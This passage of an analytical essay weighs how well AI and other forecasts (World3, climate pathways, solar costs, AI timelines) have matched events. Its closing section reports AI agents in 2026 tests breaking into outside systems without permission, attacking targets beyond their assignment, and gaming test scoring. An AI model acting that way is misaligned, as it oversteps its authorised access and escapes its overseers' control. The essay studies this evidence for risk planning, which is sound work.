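By contrast, the essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes as its baseline that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay for three kinds of obstacle: regulation or a shortage of robots and factories can hinder deployment, organisations need time to change how they work, and workers or the public may resist. On this view, AI could improve very quickly in the laboratory and still change the economy slowly.

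The argument for slow diffusion has two premises. The first, that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies, has good historical evidence behind it. The second is that those technologies are the right reference class for AI, meaning the set of past cases by which to judge it. Those who expect fast diffusion dispute the second premise. Sarma and colleagues summarise the reply of Leopold Aschenbrenner and others, which is that highly capable AI could adapt itself to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system could perhaps redesign the factory around it.

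The reply is a good reason to doubt the comparison, but it has less evidence than the opposing view because it describes systems that no ordinary firm has yet used. It also covers only some of the obstacles. A system that learns a company's procedures in a day still can't grant itself a medical licence or build a power station that quickly. The reply is strong for firms whose main obstacle is training and reorganisation, but the historical baseline seems safer for tightly regulated or physical work.

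### What the figures say about diffusion

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its release, faster than almost any software before it. Yet a study of the Danish labour market, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found minimal effects on the wider economy up to early 2024. Signing up is free and does not change how a firm works, so use can grow quickly without much economic effect.

Revenue is a better measure than sign-ups, because people have to think AI is worth paying for. The leading AI company had annualized revenue of about 20 billion dollars at the end of 2025. Workers worldwide earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, by Potlogea and Ho's estimate, so the company's revenue was about 0.04 per cent of that. Ten times as much revenue would still be less than half a per cent. Revenue understates the value of AI to users, who may gain far more than they pay, but these figures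 are hard to reconcile with AI having already replaced a large share of paid work.

Experiments on individual tasks help explain why wide use can have small effects. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the work was within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did substantially worse than colleagues without it. In the METR trial that had helped push back Lifland's forecast, programmers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Both experiments used models that are now old, so they provide little evidence of what current systems can do. The gap between believed and measured speed in the METR trial still matters, because much of the newer evidence on productivity consists of people's own estimates.

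AI's economic effects could be weak today either because it won't transform the economy or because the gains will come later. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on reorganising and see the gains only later. Electricity, for example, had no measurable effect on productivity for decades. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that small additions to the present data will settle the matter. Longer series on what firms have changed, such as how they divide work between people and AI, would help more than another count of users.

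Investment is clearer evidence for the fast view, but it measures expectations. Sarma and colleagues note that the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over ten years, a tiny fraction of what the large technology companies now spend in a single year. Companies don't spend this much on a technology they expect to matter only in 2060, though they may be spending because they fear that a rival will get there first. The companies that invest most also make many of the boldest predictions, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence.

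Chips and electricity limit AI's growth in both views. The chip factories in GATE's data took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Graphics chips in one American supercomputer lasted an average of about 2.8 years before failing, so some new chips only replace old ones. CFG adds that power stations, grids, and the packaging and memory that advanced chips need are also likely to slow growth. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the largest training run could still grow another hundredfold by 2030 despite these limits. But they make it implausible that the hardware for running AI throughout the economy could appear within months of a breakthrough, as the fastest scenarios of economic change would need.

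The choice of baseline matters most at the end of a scenario. In the earlier example, slow diffusion would almost by itself rule out the last step, in which economic growth triples by 2032. It is a much weaker objection to the step before, in which AI systems do most AI research, because the companies that build AI are also its keenest users, need nobody's licence to use it on their own code, and already work on computers. Rapid progress inside the laboratories could therefore fail to show up in growth and employment statistics, or in Nordhaus's tests.

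## Have grounded scenarios predicted better?

Nobody can yet say who is right about how fast AI will spread, because most of the years in dispute lie ahead. Other fields have scenarios old enough to compare with events. If basing premises on evidence helps, scenarios that started from measurements should have been more accurate than those that started from theory. It also matters whether a forecast was too fast, predicting events earlier than they happened, or too slow, predicting them later.

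### The Limits to Growth

In 1971 Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *World Dynamics*. It described a computer model in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another through feedback loops. A team at MIT built a larger version, World3, for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study for the Club of Rome. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline of population and industry.

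William Nordhaus, who later tested the economy for signs of a singularity, attacked Forrester's model in 1973 as "measurement without data". He counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships, and wrote that none came from actual data or empirical studies. In *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), the chemist Ugo Bardi replies that Forrester had used historical data to set the model's constants, and that Nordhaus had tested a single equation while holding everything else fixed. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates varied with income roughly as they had in reality. Bardi adds that Newton didn't find the law of gravity by fitting a curve either. But physicists accepted Newton's law because it closely predicted the planets' orbits, so the comparison only helps Forrester if his model also predicts well.

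Twenty years later, Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, conceded that the MIT team seemed to have fitted some equations to data, and called the dispute "ultimately an empirical matter". He also identified continuing technological progress as a missing premise. Using a simple growth model with rough historical values for land, resources and population, he calculated that progress of 0.25 per cent a year would be enough to prevent decline. Rich countries had managed 1 to 2 per cent. The MIT team had run sensitivity tests, such as doubling the stock of resources, but none added technological progress, and changing the model's existing inputs one at a time could not reveal that it was missing.

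The team's 1992 sequel contained predictions with dates. Nordhaus reports that its baseline had food production per person peaking in 1994 and then falling by 40 per cent over three decades. Actual food supply per person kept rising.

But later comparisons with data have often been favourable. Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) compared data on ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3. Most of the model's values were within 20 per cent of the observed ones, which she called a testament to the team's work. She then counted how often each scenario fit the data most closely, counting ties for every scenario involved.

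| Scenario | What happens in it | Times closest to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse because resources run out | 4 |
| The same with twice the resources | Collapse because of pollution | 6 |
| Exceptional technological progress | Moderate decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

Of the two scenarios with the most matches, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Herrington explains that the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020 in several cases, so a good fit up to then could not show which one the world was following. The modellers had also recalibrated World3 in 1992 using two more decades of data, so part of the fit is to numbers they already had.

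Her other measure compares rates of change over five years, and the model does worse on it. For food per person, the model's change differed from the real one by between −194 and −342 per cent, depending on the scenario. A figure below −100 per cent means that the two moved in opposite directions. Food per person was falling in all four scenarios while the real supply of calories was growing, although the model's level was only 10 to 15 per cent too low.

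In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust up to 35 of World3's parameters to fit eight data series. The average error fell by 18 per cent, and the recalibrated model put the collapse between 2024 and 2030. The algorithm raised the average life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15 and the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. It also set labour force participation at 102 per cent, which would mean more workers than people available to work. The fit became worse for food and human welfare. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, has since compared their curve for industrial output with world motor vehicle production, which does not show the slump that the curve implied by 2025.

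World3 projected faster changes in food than have occurred, and the collapse it projects is due about now. Most of its close agreement with data comes from years when nearly any sensible model would have shown growth.

### The climate pathway that became a baseline

Climate scientists run their models on a set of standard pathways for greenhouse gases. In the highest, RCP8.5, carbon dioxide almost triples by 2100 and the world becomes about 4.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better*. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) reports that researchers needed inputs quickly in 2007, so they chose a few pathways that together covered 99 per cent of the published scenarios and left the underlying social and economic stories for later. RCP8.5 was therefore the top of a range, but many people described it as "business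 as usual". Pielke's *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (2026) quotes the president of the US National Academy of Sciences and a co-author defending that description in 2021.

In April 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues published the next set of pathways in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, leaving out the previous highest-emissions pathway. They wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Their new highest pathway leads to about 3.5°C of warming.

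Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, calls this the most significant development in climate research in decades, and says that tens of thousands of papers rest on a foundation of sand. RealClimate calls that reaction bad faith, because modellers replace the pathways in every round and always meant them as projections rather than predictions. Each new set starts from more recent observations. The projections began in 1984 for the first three scenarios, and in 2000, 2005, 2014 and now 2023 for later sets.

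RealClimate is right that the update was routine, and Pielke goes too far in calling the old scenarios "impossible futures", since implausible is weaker than impossible. But he is right to object to the label "business as usual". The top of a range is useful for testing how bad things could get, but it is a poor way to show what will happen if nothing changes, and a reader who saw only the label could not tell which use was intended.

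The two sides also disagree about why the pathway became implausible. Pielke does not accept that cheap renewables or climate policy were the cause. If they were, RCP8.5 may once have been a fair baseline, but otherwise it was wrong from the start. Pielke's view has some merit. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in *Nature* in 2020 that the pathway generally needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, a theoretical premise that no trend supported. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) write that van Vuuren's team cited that article as support for the change.

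Emissions have grown more slowly than RCP8.5 assumed, but the lowest pathways were wrong too. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary by the IAMC, an association of modelling groups, reports that they assumed deeper cuts than governments have made, and that the lowest new pathway no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. It also reports that warming could still exceed 4°C on the new high pathway, because the climate's response to emissions is uncertain. A scenario can therefore be wrong about emissions without being equally wrong about temperature.

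### The price of solar power

Forecasts of energy costs come closest to a fair comparison. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from large models that combine energy, the economy and the climate. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year. A solar installation that cost 100 dollars in 2010 would have cost 77 dollars in 2020 at the average projected rate and 54 dollars at 6 per cent a year, but it cost about 20 dollars.

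The modellers had data on past costs, and many had also added theoretical premises, such as a minimum cost or a limit on how fast solar power could grow. Way and colleagues instead extended the historical relationship between a technology's cost and the amount produced so far. They relied on backtesting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the result with what followed. Their forecasting method had passed such tests on more than 50 technologies, and its errors in those tests showed how wide the ranges around new forecasts should be.

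This is good evidence for extrapolation, because both approaches forecast the same quantity over the same decade. The test still somewhat favoured extrapolation, because Way and colleagues were comparing a method they preferred with its rivals, and technologies with long cost records tend to be those that succeeded. Backtesting also needs many past cases, so it works for technology prices but not for the first automation of AI research.

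### Early dates for AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of the decade in which it was made. Experts disagreed widely with one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from ones that had already failed. Nearly all the predictions were based on judgement or theory, since there was little to measure.

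All the predicted dates that had passed by then were too early, but this is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. Until human-level AI arrives, any date that has passed must have been too early, and no later date can be shown to be too late. Stronger evidence is that experts did no better than amateurs and that the predicted date moved a year later with each passing year.

Forecasts of narrower achievements have often erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that included AI specialists and superforecasters. Participants forecast when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. The institute's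 later panel of experts has also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. These forecasts are expert judgement, but the institute graded them instead of leaving that to the forecasters, so this is one of the cleaner results about AI. Cotra's Biological Anchors report also underestimated algorithmic progress.

### Two essays with dates in them

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, when hardly anyone outside the field had talked to a language model. He wrote it year by year, extrapolating the growth of language models and judging what would follow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't notice the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years.

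It also lists errors. Kokotajlo predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He erred in the other direction on AI-written propaganda, expecting a wave that did not appear. The grader, Scott Alexander, did not score the post line by line, and he was announcing a project that he and Kokotajlo had worked on together. People also remember this post because it did well, and it is hard to say how much of that was skill without knowing how many similar posts from 2021 have been forgotten.

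Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", an essay series published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Its central premise, an extrapolation, was that computing power would grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year and that algorithms would contribute as much again, so effective compute would grow tenfold a year. An audit by Nathan Delisle a year later roughly supported this pace, although individual models were up to about a factor of three above or below the trend.

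A scorecard published two years after the essay graded eight of its claims.

| Claim | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment rises steeply towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his figures |
| Open models fade and American companies keep a lasting lead | Wrong |
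| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| Intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The claims about compute and investment were extrapolated from measurements, and both are on track. The wrong claim came from an argument that a company or country would keep its lead if it kept its algorithms secret. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. A critic replied that this is still a real lead at the frontier, and on a narrow reading of Aschenbrenner the claim could count as unresolved. The grader did not work on the essay but runs a website that tracks its predictions, and did much of the research with an AI model from Anthropic, one of the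 companies concerned.

Such verdicts can become outdated within months, as AI revenue shows. Aschenbrenner had sketched AI revenue of about 100 billion dollars a year. In March 2026, when the most generous count was around 60 billion, the scorecard listed his forecast as too fast. In August, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had passed 65 billion by the end of July.

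### Forecasting 2025

The most detailed results come from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Around the start of 2025, it asked readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the answers together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome.

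| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
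| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the respondents' ranges contained the outcome 81 per cent of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should have. On revenue and public concern, the average was 65 per cent. Respondents underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

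Their revenue forecasts show the limits of extrapolating a measured trend. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but growth sped up to 4.8-fold. The starting figure they were given was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure of 6.4 billion dollars at the end of 2024, threefold growth would have given only 19.2 billion.

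When forecasting Cybench scores, some respondents ignored the trend and argued that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies not to disclose high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Both arguments led to forecasts that were too low.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated how much a model could help people with little training in biology. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

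The respondents came mainly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on the social network X, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later forecast the benchmark results about as accurately, and in fact slightly better. One can believe in rapid progress on tests and still doubt that test results reveal much about the automation of real work. As with the early grades of AI 2027, accurate short-term forecasts do little to settle disagreements about the long term.

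### Capabilities, money and politics

The errors differ by subject. Since 2020, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in capabilities, by a wide margin in the institute's tournament and on Cybench. There are exceptions, such as SWE-bench Verified, where both AI Digest's respondents and AI 2027 overestimated progress. The survey greatly underestimated revenue, while AI 2027's forecast was close. Public concern grew less than in either forecast.

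Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey's results fit his first claim better than his second, because revenue, a rough sign of usefulness, grew faster than even a group of enthusiasts expected.

The investor-led State of AI Report (2026) offers only weak evidence that politics is harder to forecast than technology. It has published about ten predictions a year since 2018, based mainly on its authors' judgement, and has graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting partial hits as half, its predictions up to 2024 scored 63 per cent on research, 67 per cent on policy and 38 per cent on geopolitics. Policy and geopolitics together scored 55 per cent, not far below research. There were only four predictions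 on geopolitics, so one more hit would have raised that score by 25 points.

Its authors say that their misses were usually wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade conflict between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Their forecast was about three years too early, whereas Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the same controls was more than a year too late. Political forecasts seem to err both ways, which makes them harder to correct than forecasts that are always too late.

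### Why there is no clean comparison

These cases differ in what supported the forecast and who judged it, as well as in how well it did.

| Forecast | Main support | Who graded it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | Theory, partly fitted to data | Critics and sympathisers | Too fast on food |
| RCP8.5 as a baseline | Published energy models | Climate modellers and critics | Too fast on emissions |
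| Solar costs in large models | Data with assumed limits | Way and colleagues, who proposed a rival method | Too slow |
| Early dates for human-level AI | Judgement and theory | Armstrong and Sotala | Too fast where the date had passed |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Extrapolation and judgement | A later collaborator | Mostly too slow |
| "Situational Awareness" | Extrapolation, then theory | Outside writers | On pace for compute, later claims open |
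| AI Digest survey | Judgement informed by trends | The organisers and Epoch AI | Too slow on revenue, too fast on public concern |
| State of AI Report | Judgement | Its own authors | Often too fast |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert judgement | The institute | Too slow on benchmarks |

This table is not enough to calculate how much evidence improves a scenario, because few AI scenarios have reached their final dates and claims such as "automated research will speed up progress" have no date or threshold to grade them against.

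Differences in forecast length also make the records hard to compare. Scenarios tend to use measured premises for the next year or two and theoretical ones for the next decade, and the near future is easier to predict by any method. If grounded forecasts have a better record, that is partly because they predict the nearer future. Only the solar comparison avoids this problem.

Even benchmark scores can be an unreliable way to check forecasts. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4 per cent of them. Those problems make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be near 84 per cent. The median forecast was 88 per cent, so the respondents may have been wrong about the test more than about AI. Epoch AI later corrected errors affecting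 42 per cent of the FrontierMath problems, and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks midway through the forecast year. Once a benchmark saturates, its scores also can't show whether a forecast was slightly too slow or far too slow.

### What the record supports

For a quantity measured for years, the past trend is a better starting point than a theory of why it must soon stop. The solar projections are the best evidence for this, and the Cybench forecasts also support it. This holds for forecasts a few years ahead, but following the trend was not enough to predict AI revenue, because forecasters would have needed to foresee a change in the growth rate. Widening the range around a trend is therefore at least as important as choosing the right curve, and past errors are the best guide to how wide the range should be.

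The record gives much less evidence that a grounded beginning makes a scenario's later steps reliable. Versions of World3 that ended in collapse and versions that did not both matched much of the data until 2020. Forecasters with opposite views of the 2030s predicted 2025 benchmark results equally well. The theoretical steps in AI scenarios have no track record yet. The failures of early AI predictions do not provide one, because those forecasters had no systems to measure.

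Better comparisons would take little work. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's real-world effects, since its respondents had less to extrapolate from there than on benchmarks. Scenario writers could also publish a plain extrapolation of each number next to their own forecast and let someone else grade both. If a writer's theory adds anything, the forecast should beat the extrapolation within a few years, at least for quantities on which the two differ that soon.

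## When is it reasonable to plan on a premise that has no data yet?

Projections from measured trends have been fairly accurate over a few years, but many decisions about AI depend on premises that have no data yet. A laboratory has to decide how tightly to confine its systems before anyone knows how more capable ones will behave. A government may need years to hire the experts and pass the laws it would want in an emergency. These planners have to act before the data exist, and they can prepare for only some of the scenarios people have imagined.

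### Where past data run out

The best argument for using theoretical premises is that nobody can measure a situation that has never occurred. If AI systems come to do all AI research, the returns to that research may differ from any recorded in human laboratories, and nobody could detect the difference by collecting another ten years of those records.

Climate scientists face the same difficulty with the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north and could collapse. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, notes that models from about 2010 simulated a collapse this century only if about ten times as much fresh water entered the ocean as had probably caused past collapses. The models clearly had an important flaw, but no theory or measurement showed how far it distorted their predictions. Their success in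 reproducing twentieth-century temperatures didn't show this either. Katzav concludes that probabilities calculated from the models were unreliable to an unknown extent, and that planners had to take the possibility of a collapse seriously anyway.

Corey Dethier, another philosopher, objects that a model with false assumptions may still be the best one available. Katzav answers that when important policies depend on an unreliable method, people should improve or replace it, and that scientists can often state what is possible without putting a probability on it. The same doubt about reliability applies to AI trends once AI does the research.

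Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, makes the related complaint that standard methods of risk analysis concentrate on what people know and can support with evidence, which draws attention away from extreme and novel events. This is a good reason to consider theoretical premises in general, but it doesn't support any particular one.

Planners who insist on data still need theory to choose a reference class, the set of past cases they compare AI with. Suppose they want to know how quickly AI will change the economy. Electricity and other general-purpose technologies took decades. Popular software spreads in months. When a more intelligent species appeared among the apes, it took over most of the planet. AI resembles all of these in some respects, and no measurement shows which resemblance matters. Choosing among them requires a theory of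 what made the earlier changes fast or slow. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An insurer has the same problem when a marathon runner who smokes applies for a policy, but the insurer can collect data on other runners who smoke.

The last of these comparisons is hard to settle, as an exchange between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky shows. Ngo, an AI researcher, once found compelling the argument that AI would make a sudden leap because humans had made one by evolutionary standards. He became less convinced as he learned more about the human case, because a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the leap and nothing similar would happen while developers train an AI system. Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages early humans lacked, since developers can run more and more of an AI system but nobody can enlarge a human brain or merge it with others. Both may be right about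 these differences, and a single case from evolution cannot show which matters more.

### Testing a theory on nearby cases

Yudkowsky had argued about this before with Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em*. They debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an entry on LessWrong. "Foom" meant an AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought a single project could do this, while Hanson expected progress to spread across many projects and firms.

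Much of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson concerned how to reason about something unprecedented. *[SEQ RERUN] Abstraction, Not Analogy* summarises a post in which Hanson starts from the idea that every prediction ignores some information in favour of what seems more relevant. Such an abstraction succeeds if it captures the important details. The title of another Hanson post in the collected debate, "Test Near, Apply Far", sums up his rule for checking this. He argued that people can invent new mechanisms far too easily, so they should first test them on familiar cases, where mistakes will show.

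Hanson's own abstraction came from economic history. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first transition and 67-fold in the second. If a third transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months, though this extrapolates from only two transitions. So Hanson's rule did not commit him to predicting gradual change.

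Yudkowsky replied that cases which look alike on the surface can have different causes. In one post he imagined two observers, before people existed, arguing about what brains might do. The sceptic could point to billions of years of slow natural selection, and would have been unprepared for cities and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky wanted to reason from causes instead. He thought an AI system that improves the process that made it intelligent would create a feedback loop that no company or species had created. But his causal account had not passed any test on related cases, and it is easy to construct a convincing account of something nobody has seen.

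Events have settled little of this. The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* considers only predictions for which strong evidence emerged over the following 15 years or so. One commenter on it thinks only a few questions can be judged yet, and that either Yudkowsky or Hanson was clearly wrong on each of those. Hanson had praised Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand, but general-purpose neural networks have since done far better. Another comment says that computing power has mattered much more than Yudkowsky's models would suggest. Yudkowsky and Hanson mainly disagreed about the returns to research once AI does it, and the first commenter thinks it is reasonable to postpone judgement on most questions of this kind.

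Ngo later raised a version of Hanson's worry, arguing that real-world complications tend to make a neat abstraction apply less well. Yudkowsky answered that a good abstraction still applies, "just with some messiness around" it. He is right about good abstractions, but it is hard to know in advance which ones are good. Hanson's rule is the safer guide wherever a nearby case exists, because it can expose a bad theory with little effort. A theory that passes the test may still fail in the distant case, and for some theories no nearby case exists.

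### Shown to be possible, not yet refuted, refuted

Gregor Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has worked out what planners can say when they have no reliable probabilities. His paper *What's the worst case?* (2010) starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between certainty, risk and uncertainty. People know the probabilities of the outcomes under risk, but under uncertainty they know at best which outcomes are possible, and someone still has to justify that knowledge.

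Two simple rules for doing so both fail. If a future counts as possible only once somebody has shown that it is, planners will overlook most new dangers. If every future counts as possible until somebody refutes it, they will have to consider nearly anything. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, proposes to avoid this dilemma by distinguishing several kinds of possibility. In his terms, the main ones are:

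- A verified possibility: someone has shown that the hypothesis is consistent with what we know.
- A merely articulated possibility: someone has described it, but nobody has verified or refuted it.
- A falsified possibility: someone has shown that it contradicts what we know.

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, stresses that verifying a possibility does not show that it will happen. A verified possibility can still be very unlikely. Curry (2019), who applies Betz's scheme to climate change, describes Betz's notion of possibility as consistency with relevant background knowledge.

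Each status justifies different actions. Planners can require any serious plan to cope with a verified possibility, and can prepare a response without waiting for further proof that the event could happen, but how much to spend still depends on likelihood and cost. A possibility that nobody has verified or refuted deserves research into whether it could happen, along with precautions that are cheap or easy to reverse. By itself it cannot justify a large, permanent sacrifice, because other unrefuted possibilities would justify the opposite sacrifice. Planners can drop a refuted possibility for as long as the knowledge that refuted it stands. In an example Betz cites from climate science, James Hansen and colleagues concluded that they could rule out the most extreme forms of a runaway greenhouse effect.

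Deciding whether a premise is possible is harder than it sounds. The usual definition counts something as possible unless we recognise that our knowledge excludes it. Katzav objects to this and would require a possibility to be consistent with knowledge that is at least approximately right about the basic way things are. The difference matters for AI because we know so little about future systems that almost any coherent story passes the usual test. Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that where people draw the line between possible and impossible affects a decision as much as the rule they use to make it.

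### Will AI systems take access that nobody gave them?

Scenarios in which people lose control of AI usually depend on the premise that capable systems will seek resources and access they were not given. The theory behind this premise, called instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals would tend to seek more resources and options because these help with almost any goal.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Rose Hadshar, 2023) examined how much evidence supported this and two related claims. Hadshar, working with the research group AI Impacts, read the literature, compiled a database of examples and interviewed six researchers, none of whom was sceptical of existential risk from AI.

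The best evidence was for specification gaming, in which a system does what its designers literally asked for instead of what they meant. OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course, and it went round in circles collecting points, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish. A health-care algorithm trained to predict costs rated Black patients as less sick than white patients even when the Black patients had more chronic illnesses, because less money was spent on Black patients' care. But nobody could show that such behaviour would become extreme enough to threaten humanity.

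Hadshar found less evidence for goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Researchers trained one agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. But this and the other examples were demonstrations, and researchers could not look inside the systems to check whether they had learned a goal at all.

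In 2023, the premise that AI systems would seek power had good theoretical support but little support from observation. Alexander Turner and colleagues had proved that, in a standard mathematical model of decisions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. Their proofs concern idealised agents, and only experience could show how closely trained neural networks resemble them. Language models had expressed a wish for resources or for avoiding shutdown, but they may only have been reproducing similar text from their training data. There were some demonstrations of power-seeking in toy environments, but Hadshar knew of no convincing example in a real-world system and judged the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

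She suggested that examples might be missing because the systems of 2023 were not yet capable or goal-directed enough. People can use this explanation to defend a theory indefinitely unless they say when the examples should appear. Still, it implied that some would appear as AI became more capable, and they have. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations without permission, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anadolu Agency's report of a disclosure by Anthropic.

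Evaluations also provide evidence. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The same month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

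These findings support only part of the premise.

| Part of the premise | Support in 2023 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sometimes take access that nobody gave them. | Toy examples | Observed, mainly in tests |
| They do so more often as they become more capable. | A few early experiments | The incidents, and one comparison of two models |
| They do so in pursuit of many different goals. | Proofs about idealised agents | Little beyond the proofs |
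| They seek lasting power and keep it despite their developers. | Theory | Theory; the incidents provide no example |
| People permanently lose control as a result. | Theory | Theory |

METR investigated the incident at OpenAI and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. That fits the theory in one respect, because the agents used access as a means to an ordinary end. But it also looks like specification gaming, and a goal limited to one test is very different from a lasting pursuit of power. The evidence is also weaker because these were hacking tests, in which the systems were told to attack something, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. A system that broke into its employer's accounts while doing ordinary office work would be more surprising, and better evidence for the later parts of the premise.

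### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Suppose a laboratory can isolate its test systems for 2 million dollars a year. If the systems will seek access they were not given, a breach this year will cost 100 million dollars, and isolation will prevent 80 per cent of the damage. Otherwise, the laboratory will gain nothing from the 2 million it spends.

At a probability of 5 per cent, isolation prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or 4 million dollars, which is twice its cost. At 0.5 per cent it prevents an expected loss of only 0.4 million and is not worth buying. The two sides balance at:

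2 / (0.8 × 100) = 2.5 per cent

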